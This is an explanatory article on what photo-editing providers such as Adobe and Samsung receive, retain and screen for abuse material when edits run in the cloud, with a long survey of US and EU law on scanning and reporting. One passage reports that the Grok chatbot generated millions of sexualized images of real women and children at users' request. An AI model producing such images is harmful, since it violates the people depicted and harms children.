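# Privacy promises and safety screening when photo and file editing moves to the cloud

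## Why cloud editing lets a provider see what a local program did not

Cloud editing means changing photos and other files on a company's servers instead of on the user's own device. When the user asks for a change, the app sends all or part of the file to the company that runs the service (the provider), whose computers make the change and send back the result. For decades, most photo software edited photos on the user's own device. Generative AI changed that because many of the models that can generate convincing new image content are too large for an ordinary home computer.

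Once a file reaches the provider's servers, the provider can check it for illegal or abusive content, a practice known here as safety screening. Its main target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Screening helps to protect children, but it also means that a company examines pictures their owners may have thought were private.

### One edit, done locally and in the cloud

A user who wants to remove a stranger from a family beach photo can paint over the stranger with the Remove tool in Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, and the software fills the gap with sand and sea. *Photoshop's NEW On-Device AI Remove Tool*, by the photographer Dewis, describes three ways the tool can fill the gap. With generative AI off, a conventional algorithm on the user's computer fills it from the surrounding pixels. With generative AI on and set to "Cloud", Photoshop sends the selection to Adobe's servers, where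 a model generates the new pixels. With the setting on "Device", which Adobe added in May 2026, the user first downloads a model of just under 5 GB, and the computer then generates the pixels itself.

The user does much the same thing in each case, but what Adobe receives is very different. If the removal runs on the user's computer, no part of the photo has to leave it. CShubert (2026), Adobe's product manager for Photoshop, told users in *Release Notes* that the downloaded model needs no internet connection, which they can check by switching off the Wi-Fi. The check covers only the edit, so if the user later saves the photo to Adobe's cloud storage, Adobe still receives it.

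In Cloud mode, Adobe's servers receive picture content. The model has to match the new pixels to those around the gap, so it also needs some of the surroundings, which in this photo include the children. The version Adobe released in November also removes shadows and reflections (Adobe, 2026), so the software must examine parts of the picture that the user never painted over.

Providers can usually also tell who sent an image. OpenAI sells image editing to other software companies through a programming interface, or API. Its guidance for those companies, *Build with child safety in mind*, asks them to send a stable identifier for each end user with every image edit, so that abuse can be traced to one person.

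For now, getting good results without an upload mostly requires an expensive computer. Adobe's requirements for Device mode on a Mac include an M1 Pro chip or later and 24 GB of memory. On a Windows machine with an NVIDIA graphics card, the card needs at least 14 GB of its own memory. 9to5Mac's *Adobe Photoshop update brings on-device AI processing, but there is a catch* (2026) notes that Photoshop greys out the option on lesser Macs, where the AI version of the tool works only through the cloud. The older non-generative mode is still available, but it gives weaker results on complicated backgrounds.

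Users can also find it hard to tell which tools upload anything. According to Duke University's *Dreaming in Clean Data* (2026), Photoshop often runs Select Subject and Remove Background on the user's machine, while Generative Fill sends the selection and the typed instruction to Adobe. All of these tools rely on AI models, so an "AI" label on a button doesn't show whether the tool uploads anything. A Photoshop user posting as Mario284044848r97 (2025), whose company did not allow cloud services, asked on Adobe's forum whether the AI denoise and sharpen tools ran locally. An Adobe employee replied that they ran on Adobe's servers.

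### Why an encrypted connection does not keep the provider out

Cloud services routinely encrypt uploads, which scrambles the data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Who holds the key depends on the kind of encryption, so someone else may be able to look at an encrypted photo, even though a user could reasonably assume that nobody can.

Encryption in transit, indicated by the "https" in a web address, protects a photo as it travels between the user's device and the server. It stops the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, for example, from reading the photo on its way. The server decrypts the photo when it arrives. OpenAI's *Your data*, which explains how the company handles what API customers send, says that for requests to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a contractor, Cloudflare, so that this decryption happens inside the chosen region.

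Encryption at rest prevents someone who steals a provider's disk from reading the files on it. But the provider usually holds the keys, so its own software can open the files whenever it needs to. In some arrangements, the customer holds the keys instead. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that OpenAI was developing for business customers in August 2026. Under this design, OpenAI's staff cannot open the stored content, but automated systems still check it for misuse.

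Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' own devices hold the keys. This suits messaging because the company only has to pass messages along, which it can do without reading them.

An editing service has to read the photo as well as transmit it. A digital photo is a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. To replace the stranger with sea, the model calculates new numbers from the ones around the gap, which show the line of the horizon, the texture of the sand and the direction of the light. Good encryption makes those numbers look random, so the model couldn't work from an encrypted photo. The server therefore decrypts the photo, runs the model on the readable version and encrypts the result before sending it back. This gives the provider a readable copy of the photo, even though the connection is secure throughout.

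Some techniques can keep a provider from seeing the data, but they have limits. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on data without decrypting it, but *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) judged it "not currently practical" for AI features in encrypted messaging. The study recommended processing on the user's own device wherever possible. Confidential computing lets the model work on a readable image inside server hardware that, unlike an ordinary server, is designed to keep the operator from seeing it.

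### Inspecting, retaining and training

A provider that holds a readable photo, even for a few seconds, can inspect it with software or human reviewers and retain a copy after the edit is finished. It can also train on the photo, which means using it to adjust a model that will later serve other people. These are separate decisions, so a company can keep a promise about one while doing either of the others.

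Under OpenAI's API terms, for example, the company does not train on images submitted for editing unless the customer opts in. It still scans every image for CSAM on submission. By default, it also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain customer content, for up to 30 days and sometimes longer.

A provider can also inspect images it has promised not to retain. Under Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI offers to approved business customers, the company normally keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. But it still scans images and keeps any flagged as possible CSAM for manual review, whatever the customer's retention setting. OpenAI has good reason to do this, since US law requires it to report apparent CSAM. However, its August 2026 announcement put the exception in a footnote, where a hospital or law firm could easily miss it, while the main text said that customer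 content was not available to staff for review.

The word "training" can also cover less than users suppose. In one version of its FAQ on the subject, Adobe (2023) said that it had trained the first model of Firefly, its family of generative models, on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and public-domain work. It also said there that it might analyse content on its servers to improve its products. A provider may treat this kind of machine analysis, often called content analytics, separately from training generative AI, and confusion between the two contributed to a public dispute over Adobe's terms in 2024. Adobe excluded files processed and stored on the user's own device from its analysis. Evergreen State College's *Adobe AI Model Training and Content Analysis*, a help page for the US college's staff and students, quotes the same limit. It adds that Adobe automatically opts college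 accounts out of the analysis, while people with personal accounts have to opt out themselves.

Providers that inspect files often end up keeping them. A human reviewer cannot check a flagged image that the provider has already deleted, and some misuse shows up only when the provider looks at many requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the AI company Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a system meant to find patterns of misuse without holding readable customer data. A company that promises to keep nothing therefore limits how it can screen, unless it builds a more elaborate system.

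### Why providers screen uploads

The strongest reason for screening is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, companies report suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports on to law enforcement. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for that year, nearly all from companies, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files attached.

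Detecting either known or new abuse material requires the readable image, which a cloud editor already has. Known material is what reviewers have already confirmed and listed. To find it, a provider computes a perceptual hash of each upload, a short code that stays the same or similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image, and compares it with a list of codes from confirmed CSAM. NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before its code goes on the list, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC had shared 12.1 million such codes with 78 companies. New material is on no list, so finding it requires a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether an image belongs to a category such as nudity or sexual abuse.

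Editing tools in particular attract this material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 reports that involved generative AI. More than 145,000 described people using an AI tool to engage with or alter a CSAM file without typing an instruction, and more than 30,000 described people who uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate CSAM. Only about 7,000 concerned people generating or possessing AI-made CSAM. These are reports, not convictions, and about 200,000 more were too vague to classify. Uploads may also dominate the reports because companies that scan uploads will mostly find uploads. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that an editing service can leave the problem to social networks and file hosts.

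Providers also have to worry about what their tools produce from innocent photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the reporters estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total. Its definition of "sexualized" included swimwear, so its numbers cover much more than nudity. Scanning uploads for CSAM would have done little to prevent this, because many of the originals were ordinary pictures. A provider has to check the request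 or the result to stop this kind of abuse, and X eventually restricted what people could ask Grok's public account to make.

The legal risk has also grown. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated CSAM and sexual or intimate AI content made without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they put an AI system on the EU market, and Kitson lists abuse detection as one example (*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

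### What users have to lose

Most people who upload a photo have done nothing wrong, and many have good reasons to keep it private. Some of these reasons are commercial. Dewis mentions embargoed advertising campaigns and confidential documents, and notes that contracts sometimes require a retoucher to do all the work on their own hardware. Uploading a file under such a contract is a breach, even if the provider deletes it a second later.

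Medical and family photos raise a different worry about false positives, which are harmless images that a detector flags. Suppose a parent photographs a rash on a toddler's body for the doctor and brightens the picture with a cloud tool. The photo is new, so it should not match any list of known material. But a classifier, which relies on appearance instead of a list, may flag it partly because the child is unclothed.

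A parent whom a provider wrongly reported could lose an account and come to the attention of the police. OpenAI suggests that developers consider permanently banning accounts used to violate CSAM rules. It also tells them to include as much information as possible in reports, and points to NCMEC's reporting fields, which include IP addresses and device IDs. OpenAI advises developers to keep humans in the loop as well, and a careful reviewer may well catch the mistake before a report goes out, but the reviewer has to look at the photo to do so.

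## Tracing what leaves the device during a cloud edit

A provider can only screen, keep or train on what it receives, so anyone who wants to limit these uses has to find out what each edit sends. Because tools in the same program can handle files differently, it works best to audit one feature at a time with an ordinary file, and to follow every copy of that file until someone deletes it.

### Five questions to ask about a feature

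1. What does the app send? It might be the whole file, or only the area the user selected and some of its surroundings. The app may add the typed instruction (the prompt), an account ID and metadata such as the place where the user took the photo.
2. Where does the provider process the upload, and on whose computers?
3. What does the provider cache or log? A cache holds data briefly so that the service runs smoothly, while a log is a record that the provider keeps on purpose.
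4. Who else receives any of it?
5. What ends the life of each copy? It could be a timer, a user pressing "delete", the end of a contract, or nothing at all.

An auditor can run experiments to learn part of what leaves the device. Switching off the internet connection shows whether a feature needs a server. Encryption hides an upload's contents but not its size, so the auditor can also make the same small selection in a small picture and a very large one, and compare how much data the app sends. If the upload grows with the picture, the app is probably sending more than the selection.

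These experiments can't show what happens on the server. For that, the auditor depends on what the provider publishes or agrees to in a contract, and should note each document's date and which customers it covers.

### What Adobe receives from Generative Fill, and how long it keeps it

Suppose the user with the beach photo selects the stranger, opens Photoshop's Generative Fill and types "empty sand". *Adobe Firefly for Enterprise* (Adobe, 2025), a security fact sheet, gives the most detailed public account of what happens next. It covers business customers who use Firefly through its website, so it is only an approximate guide to Photoshop on a home computer.

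According to the fact sheet, the website uploads the prompt and any "reference content", which includes the image area the user masked for editing. Adobe may store these along with the user's settings, the time and a pseudonymous account ID. Adobe doesn't mention camera metadata, such as location, so a cautious auditor would test whether it is uploaded or strip it out first.

Adobe also leaves unclear how much of the image around a selection it receives. In *What does Photoshop upload when using AI Generative Fill*, simond22 (2025) wrote that their company had blocked Photoshop's internet access because nobody there could find out. An Adobe community manager's public answer contained only links to legal and product pages. Another user, Jonathan5E0F (2025), asked in *Detecting Photo* whether the tool would detect a dog in a backyard if the user selected only some grass. Adobe replied that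 Generative Fill is "contextually aware of your image", which doesn't establish how much of the image it sends.

Adobe processes Firefly inputs in Amazon's data centers in the eastern and western United States, wherever the user lives. If someone in Berlin edits a photo with Firefly, the photo therefore crosses the Atlantic, even if Adobe later stores the result in Europe.

The fact sheet gives these retention periods:

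| What Adobe holds | How long |
|---|---|
| Selected image content, as in Generative Fill | Up to 24 hours, in a cache |
| Log of generations | 90 days |
| Feedback, including the image the user rated | 6 months, or longer if the law requires it |
| Generation history: the result, prompt, settings and any reference content | Until the user deletes it |
| A hash of the image for Content Credentials, Adobe's label showing how an image was made | Indefinitely |
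| Full-resolution copies of some generated images, if the customer has bought legal protection for them | Length of the contract |

The 24-hour figure is most likely to reassure customers, but it covers only the upload. The result can show much the same scene, and it stays in the generation history until someone removes it. Readers can't tell what the 90-day log contains, because Adobe lists prompts, settings, times, some reference images and account IDs as one group and gives the retention periods for history, logs and feedback beside the whole group.

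In its fact sheet for developers who use the Firefly API, Adobe also says it deletes Generative Fill's reference content after 24 hours. But in *generative fill security*, an Adobe forum thread about company security rules, Stohlmeyer (2024) replied that Adobe deletes the image once the generation is complete. The reply is marked as the correct answer. This difference hardly matters for most family photos, but a retoucher who has promised a client immediate deletion would break that promise if Adobe keeps the image for 24 hours.

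None of the figures in the table is a commitment to personal subscribers. The general Firefly FAQ, updated in November 2026, explains what Adobe trains on but gives no retention periods. The closest thing to a consumer equivalent is Adobe's *View generation history*, a help page from June 2026. It says Firefly automatically saves every image, video and audio clip it generates to the user's cloud storage, and that users can permanently delete individual items.

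The figures don't apply to neighboring features either. Firefly Creative Production, which businesses use to crop images or replace backgrounds in bulk, runs on the same website, but its fact sheet from the same month (Adobe, 2025) gives 12 hours for uploaded images and 30 days for results.

### How one click moves part of a file under a different rule

Adobe's General Terms of Use, last published in October 2025, govern what Adobe may do with a copy while storing it (Adobe, 2025). They divide users' files into "Local Content," which is stored on the user's device, and "Cloud Content," which users upload to Adobe's servers or create with its cloud services. Adobe promises not to scan or review Local Content. It may automatically scan Cloud Content for illegal or abusive material such as CSAM, and a person may look at it if someone reports it or an automated system flags it.

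The definition of Cloud Content doesn't depend on where the user saves the file, though a user could easily read this as a distinction between files saved on a laptop and files saved in Adobe's cloud storage. The beach photo begins as Local Content. When the user clicks "Generate", the part that Photoshop uploads, which may include the children, becomes Cloud Content. The new patch of sand is also Cloud Content because a cloud service made it. The rest of the photo never leaves the laptop, and the promise not to scan still covers it.

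Photoshop then puts the new sand into the file on the user's disk, where it arguably fits both definitions. This probably matters little in practice, because Adobe says it doesn't scan what is on the device. But Adobe may already have scanned part of "beach.psd", even though the file has never been in cloud storage.

Adobe's separate terms for generative AI confirm this reading. Under the version that took effect in April 2026, Adobe (2026) treats whatever a user enters into a generative feature, and whatever the feature produces, as the user's content under the General Terms. Adobe may automatically block an input that it believes violates the law, its terms or someone else's rights. It may also screen the output and block it before the user sees it.

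The rules on human review are less consistent. The General Terms limit it to a few situations, such as a request for support or content that someone has flagged. In its user guidelines for generative AI, updated in May 2026, Adobe says it may review prompts, inputs and results both automatically and manually to prevent abuse, and it doesn't require that they be flagged first. Adobe may intend the same limits to apply, but these documents don't give a designer enough basis to tell users that people look only at flagged images.

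### Finding the screening step

Adobe reserves the right to block inputs and screen outputs, but its enterprise fact sheet includes no safety check in its description of how data moves. The fact sheet lists twelve steps, from the user's first click to the final download. The website uploads the prompt and images in the third step. Firefly generates the new content in the fifth, then caches the result and saves it to the user's history in the sixth.

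On a page about its approach to generative AI, Adobe says it does apply safeguards "at prompt, and during output", as well as before training and during generation. The diagram may leave these checks out because it covers security and storage, or because detailed descriptions would help people evade them. Either reason would be understandable, but the omission means a reader can't tell whether Adobe checks the uploaded image itself or only the prompt and the result, or whether a blocked request leaves a record. The retention figures include no period for flagged content, so it is also unclear whether the 24-hour limit applies to a photo that a detector has flagged.

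In the April 2026 terms, Adobe says it may screen outputs using "available technologies, vendors, or processes". The mention of vendors allows for the possibility that Adobe sends images to another company, but doesn't show that it does.

A business customer can ask Adobe these questions directly. The designer of a new feature can keep them from arising by including the safety check as a step in the data-flow diagram and listing what it reads, what it records and who can open the record.

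### When another company's model makes the edit

Until September 2025, Generative Fill in Photoshop used Adobe's own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Adobe added one model from Google that month and one from Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models. By December 2026, Adobe's list of partner models had grown to several dozen across its products. Generative Fill still offers models from Google and Black Forest Labs, while Prompt to edit, which changes a whole image from a typed instruction, also offers one from OpenAI.

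When a Photoshop user picks a partner's model from the menu, the rest of the screen stays much the same, but the photo takes a longer route. According to Adobe's fact sheet for enterprise customers, *Partner Models in Adobe Creative Cloud* (2026), Photoshop sends the prompt and reference content to Adobe's "Partner Gateway", which checks that the user has enough credits and passes the material to the partner. The partner's model generates the image and returns it through the gateway. Adobe then attaches Content Credentials and saves the result, the prompt and any reference images to the user's generation history.

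Adobe says the gateway keeps no thumbnails or other versions of the user's reference image, but the partner may store inputs, outputs or both in a different location. Adobe refers customers to the partner's terms for details. Partners are responsible for testing their own models for harm and bias, and Adobe doesn't validate what they report.

Adobe is much firmer about training. It offers a partner model only if the developer or hosting company agrees by contract not to train on users' content, and it says that prompts and inputs are used only to generate the user's results. This is a valuable protection, but a partner could honor it and still keep abuse-monitoring logs, as OpenAI does by default for its API customers. Adobe doesn't publish its retention arrangements with OpenAI or any other partner.

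Users can easily misunderstand what leaves the device. In *Photoshop + Nanobanana*, a designer posting as N385499802kn4 (2025) asked whether Google could access or retain unreleased client work edited with its model. An Adobe community manager replied that Adobe does not share data with third parties such as Google "for model training or analysis". Adobe's later fact sheet shows the partner hosting the model, in which case the partner has to receive the image to edit it, but the designer could reasonably have concluded from the manager's statement that Google would receive nothing. The manager added that partner models may temporarily store selected regions and that there may be a "short-term review" for abuse, without saying how long either lasts.

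Which terms cover a partner model also depends on the user's contract with Adobe. If an enterprise customer uses the model with Adobe credits, Adobe treats it as part of its own product and covers it under the customer's agreement. For people on the standard terms, Adobe treats the same model as a third-party service, whose use is "solely between you and the third party". An individual photographer therefore has to read Google's or Black Forest Labs' terms to find out what happens to a photo, while a large agency can start with its own contract.

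An auditor can't always tell from the developer's name who runs a model. Adobe warns that when people use certain models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou, their prompts and reference files go to those companies. Its list of those models omits an image editor by Alibaba, another Chinese company. Someone else may host that editor, or the list may be incomplete. An auditor should ask who hosts a model as well as who developed it.

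### Samsung's promise of immediate deletion

Samsung makes a much simpler promise about Generative Edit, its cloud photo-editing feature. In *When I use AI photo editing features, does my photo get uploaded*, Samsung says that it deletes customer data from its servers "as soon as the generation is complete" and never uses that data for machine learning or targeted ads. The page is dated January 2024, and its wording was the same in July 2026.

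If Samsung's statement is accurate and complete, its users are better off than Adobe's because there is no 24-hour cache and no copy on the server that they must remember to delete. Users can also understand the statement without reading a contract. But it is only two sentences long, and an auditor would struggle to answer the five questions from it. Samsung doesn't say whether "customer data" includes prompts and logs, who runs the servers, or what happens when a generation fails. The page's title is also a question about whether someone can see the photo, and Samsung answers only that the cloud is "secure".

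Samsung also doesn't mention safety screening. If it screens photos, it either discards what it finds or makes an exception to immediate deletion, and users would want to know which. Adobe discloses more retention partly because its documents are more detailed overall, so a designer comparing the two companies should be careful not to penalize Adobe for disclosing more.

### How an audit can go wrong

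A single test may not show whether a feature uploads data, because its behavior can vary between edits. When Adobe was testing generative AI in the Remove tool, Stotzner explained in *Generative AI in the Remove Tool for Photoshop (Beta)* that the tool would default to "Auto" mode for anyone who had accepted the Firefly terms. In this mode, Photoshop automatically determines when to use Adobe's servers. It could use them for an area of any size, depending on the object, and would always use them for areas above 1,000 pixels. An auditor who removed a speck of dust might therefore see no upload, while a user who removed a person with the same brush would trigger one. CreativePro's *Tidying Up a Photo with the Remove Tool in Photoshop* recommends Auto mode and describes the tool as combining device and cloud processing automatically.

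Settings can also differ between computers. BMCC's *AI-Assisted Tools in Photoshop* shows a preference that switches Select Subject and Remove Background between "Device" and "Cloud". The auditor should record these settings and repeat the test with small and large areas, both online and offline. One beta tester found that the Remove tool failed offline whenever Photoshop tried to use generative AI, which makes the switch to cloud processing easy to spot.

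Thumbnails are easy to overlook because they are not the file the user uploaded. When a business user adds a style reference to Firefly, Adobe stores a thumbnail of it with the user's identity and prompt, separately from the 24-hour cache. Elsewhere in the same fact sheet, Adobe says it stores the uploaded image itself for certain matching options. The two passages may describe different options, but an auditor who read only the first would miss the stored image. Content Credentials sometimes include a thumbnail of the result, and Adobe keeps a copy of the credentials in its cloud.

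Sync folders and sharing buttons can upload far more than an AI tool does. If Photoshop saves the beach photo to a folder that syncs to Adobe's cloud, the entire file becomes Cloud Content, even if the user never uses a generative feature. 9to5Mac noted that users can also send local Photoshop files to Firefly Boards, an online workspace, from the Share panel or the Export menu. After a user deletes the cloud copy, Adobe may keep some copies in routine backups for a period it doesn't specify. If the user cancels a subscription, the terms allow Adobe to delete the user's files after 30 days but don't require it to.

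Using a feedback button can extend how long a copy of an image is kept from a day to half a year. If an enterprise user gives a bad result a thumbs-down, Adobe stores the image with the user's identity so that it can investigate the complaint. The General Terms also let Adobe use feedback, including examples that involve the user's content, for its business purposes. Users are unlikely to think about this when they rate a bad result, so a designer could show a short notice next to the button, or send the rating without the image unless the user agrees to attach it.

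Adobe normally lets people opt out of content analytics, but anyone who uses a beta version agrees that Adobe may analyze their content, with human review, even if they have opted out elsewhere. Evergreen State College quotes a similar exception from Adobe's notice to the college's users, who are opted out automatically except from product improvement programs they choose to join. The beta terms can cover a single feature as well as a whole app. In December 2026, for example, Adobe's layout program InDesign included an AI assistant labeled beta, so a company that had banned beta software could still have had a beta feature running inside an approved program.

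## Establishing which screening the law requires, permits or forbids

An audit shows what a provider can inspect, but whether it must, may or must not do so depends on the country and the kind of service. As of early December 2026, neither US nor EU law required a photo-editing service to search its users' uploads for CSAM. In the UK, rules that should take effect in February 2027 will require large platforms to search for it, but only in content users share publicly.

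### United States: a duty to report, but none to search

The main US duty comes from section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, which requires a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Under a 2024 amendment, a provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

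The statute also explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for abuse. A provider can therefore never look for CSAM without violating this law, but if it does check uploads, it must report any CSAM it finds.

The reporting duty very likely covers companies that offer cloud editing. It applies to anyone who offers the public a "remote computing service", which federal law defines as computer storage or processing over a communications network. A tool like Generative Fill, which processes part of a photo on Adobe's servers, seems to fit that definition. If the edit runs entirely on the user's computer, the company normally learns nothing it could report.

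It is harder to say when a provider has "actual knowledge" if software screens the images. A reviewer who opens an image and recognizes CSAM clearly has it. A classifier's estimate that an image has a 60% chance of being CSAM may not count as knowledge until a person checks the image. A match with an image on a list of known CSAM is much stronger evidence. A provider would still be unwise to let flagged images accumulate unreviewed, because a prosecutor could argue that it was deliberately avoiding knowledge.

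US law also leaves providers largely free to search their own servers. Most get users' consent through their terms of service. The Stored Communications Act, which limits when a provider may disclose users' content, makes an exception for reports to NCMEC.

### Why a duty to search could backfire in court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read someone's private files. It doesn't restrict a private company acting on its own initiative. But if the company searches as an agent of the government, the Amendment applies, and a court may exclude the resulting evidence from a criminal trial.

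Defendants have often argued that providers that scan for CSAM are government agents, and appeals courts have generally rejected this because the providers chose to scan. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that AOL's duty to report CSAM did not make the company a government agent when it scanned its users' files. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about Google in *United States v. Miller* (2020).

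If Congress required providers to search, prosecutors could no longer rely on that argument. The nearest precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. The Supreme Court treated tests by private railways as searches under the Fourth Amendment, even where the rules authorized the tests without requiring them. It then upheld the tests because of the government's interest in safety, so a court might uphold compulsory CSAM scanning too. A court might also admit the evidence because police had relied on the law in good faith. But until the courts settled the matter, every defendant caught by a compulsory scan would have a new argument for excluding the evidence, and some convictions could be lost.

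The Fourth Amendment also affects what happens after a voluntary scan. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images that matched its list of CSAM, although none of its employees had looked at those particular files. The Ninth Circuit held that a police officer needed a warrant to open them. The Second Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier accepted similar warrantless police searches.

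Because of this disagreement, a provider's review process can affect a prosecution. Police can generally view a flagged image without a warrant if an employee has already viewed it, but in some parts of the country they need a warrant if only software has checked it. NCMEC's reporting form includes a field for whether the provider viewed the file, so the system should record this accurately for each image, not just for each account.

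### Two lawsuits over what Apple chose not to scan

Two lawsuits test whether a company can be liable for failing to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In one, a proposed class action in California, two people using the names "Amy" and "Jessica" accused Apple of failing to stop or limit the spread of CSAM on iCloud, its online storage service. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that US District Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 14 July. Wise accepted Apple's defense under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

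Wise also found that no existing law requires companies to proactively identify and report CSAM, and said that lawmakers, not the court, should fix the problem. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again. They could still appeal, and their lawyer said in July that they were evaluating their options.

The ruling supports the usual reading of section 2258A, but it comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't discourage voluntary screening, since Wise decided only that Apple was not liable for failing to do more.

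West Virginia has brought its own case against Apple. The state alleges that Apple's business practices safeguard CSAM (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 7 July 2026), and its complaint also covers product design (Dickerson, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*, 2026). A federal court sent the case back to state court in July 2026.

The return to state court settles only where the case will be heard. Apple can raise Section 230 there too, but the state judge doesn't have to follow Wise. If West Virginia won an order forcing Apple to scan iCloud, people prosecuted as a result could argue that Apple had searched their files on the government's behalf.

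### European Union: why scanning messages needs an exception

EU law gives private messages more protection than most other files on a company's servers. The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on electronic communications, protects the confidentiality of messages and of data about them, such as who wrote to whom. Since 21 December 2020 it has also covered messaging apps, web-based email and internet calls. Before then, companies that scanned these services for CSAM had to comply only with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

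The EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 to let the scanning continue, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. Talks on another extension failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had wanted two more years on the same terms.

The exception therefore lapsed, but Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue voluntary detection, according to Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*. They had strong child-protection reasons to keep scanning, but they were taking a legal risk unless a national law allowed it.

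The EU restored the exception in July. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that Parliament amended the articles on scope and conditions on 9 July. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, appeared on 28 July in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2026), the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal. The regulation took effect three days later and applies until 3 April 2028.

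The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows, but doesn't require, messaging and email providers to scan for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. This exception doesn't cover scanning audio, or any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out using the exception to check a message on the user's phone just before the app encrypts it.

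A provider that relies on the exception must, among other things:

- use the least privacy-intrusive technology available and keep errors as low as possible;
- assess the effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority before using a technology, with a temporary allowance for some that were already in use;
- have a person confirm new CSAM or suspected grooming before reporting it;
- tell users clearly that it scans their messages, and give them a way to complain;
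- publish a yearly report that includes error rates for each technology.

The regulation requires human oversight of the system as a whole, but not a human check of each match with known material. The provider also needs a legal basis under the GDPR, because the regulation lifts only the ePrivacy restrictions.

### Which EU rules apply to a photo editor

A photo editor that has no messaging feature probably doesn't need the exception. The relevant EU definition covers services that let a limited number of people exchange information directly, with the sender choosing who receives it. It excludes services in which such communication is only a minor feature tied to another service. A user who sends a beach photo to Adobe's servers to have a stranger removed isn't communicating with another person.

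Private cloud storage should fall outside the definition for the same reason. A shared album with a comment box is a less clear case, though the comments may be minor enough not to count. If the storage app adds direct messages between users, the provider should assume that the ePrivacy rules cover those messages.

The hardest case is an editor inside an encrypted messaging app. Suppose a user asks the app to brighten a photo on the provider's servers before sending it to a friend. The server has a readable copy while it makes the edit, but the app will encrypt the photo when the user sends it. The provider could argue that the photo isn't yet a communication. A regulator could answer that the user opened it in a chat to send it, and that the exception doesn't allow the scan. A designer would be safer keeping this edit on the phone, or getting legal advice before adding a scan.

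Even where the messaging rules don't apply, the GDPR covers almost any photo that shows an identifiable person. The provider needs a legal basis for checking the photo, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the benefits of the check against its effect on users. Consent is a poor basis because users must be free to refuse, and people with CSAM would refuse. The GDPR sets stricter rules for health information, which a parent's picture of a toddler's rash can reveal, and for data about criminal offenses.

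Moving the check to the user's device doesn't necessarily avoid the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(3) of the directive restricts companies from reading information on a user's device without consent, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. An editing app has to read a photo to edit it, but searching the photo for CSAM is a different purpose. Regulation 2026/1881 doesn't create an exception to Article 5(3), so a provider designing an on-device check needs to consider that article separately.

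The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, also requires storage providers to give people a way to report illegal content. If providers learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, they must promptly tell the authorities. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store, but it allows providers to search voluntarily in good faith without losing their protection from liability. A cloud editor that saves users' images, as Firefly does in its generation history, may count as a storage provider.

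### The unfinished permanent EU law

The EU has been negotiating a permanent law, the CSA Regulation, since 2022. The European Commission's proposal would have allowed authorities to order scanning, including in encrypted chats. Parliament's 2023 position kept compulsory scanning but limited it to suspects and required a court order. The Council's position, agreed in November 2025, made scanning voluntary. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* that Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, was disappointed by the Council's version and preferred Parliament's.

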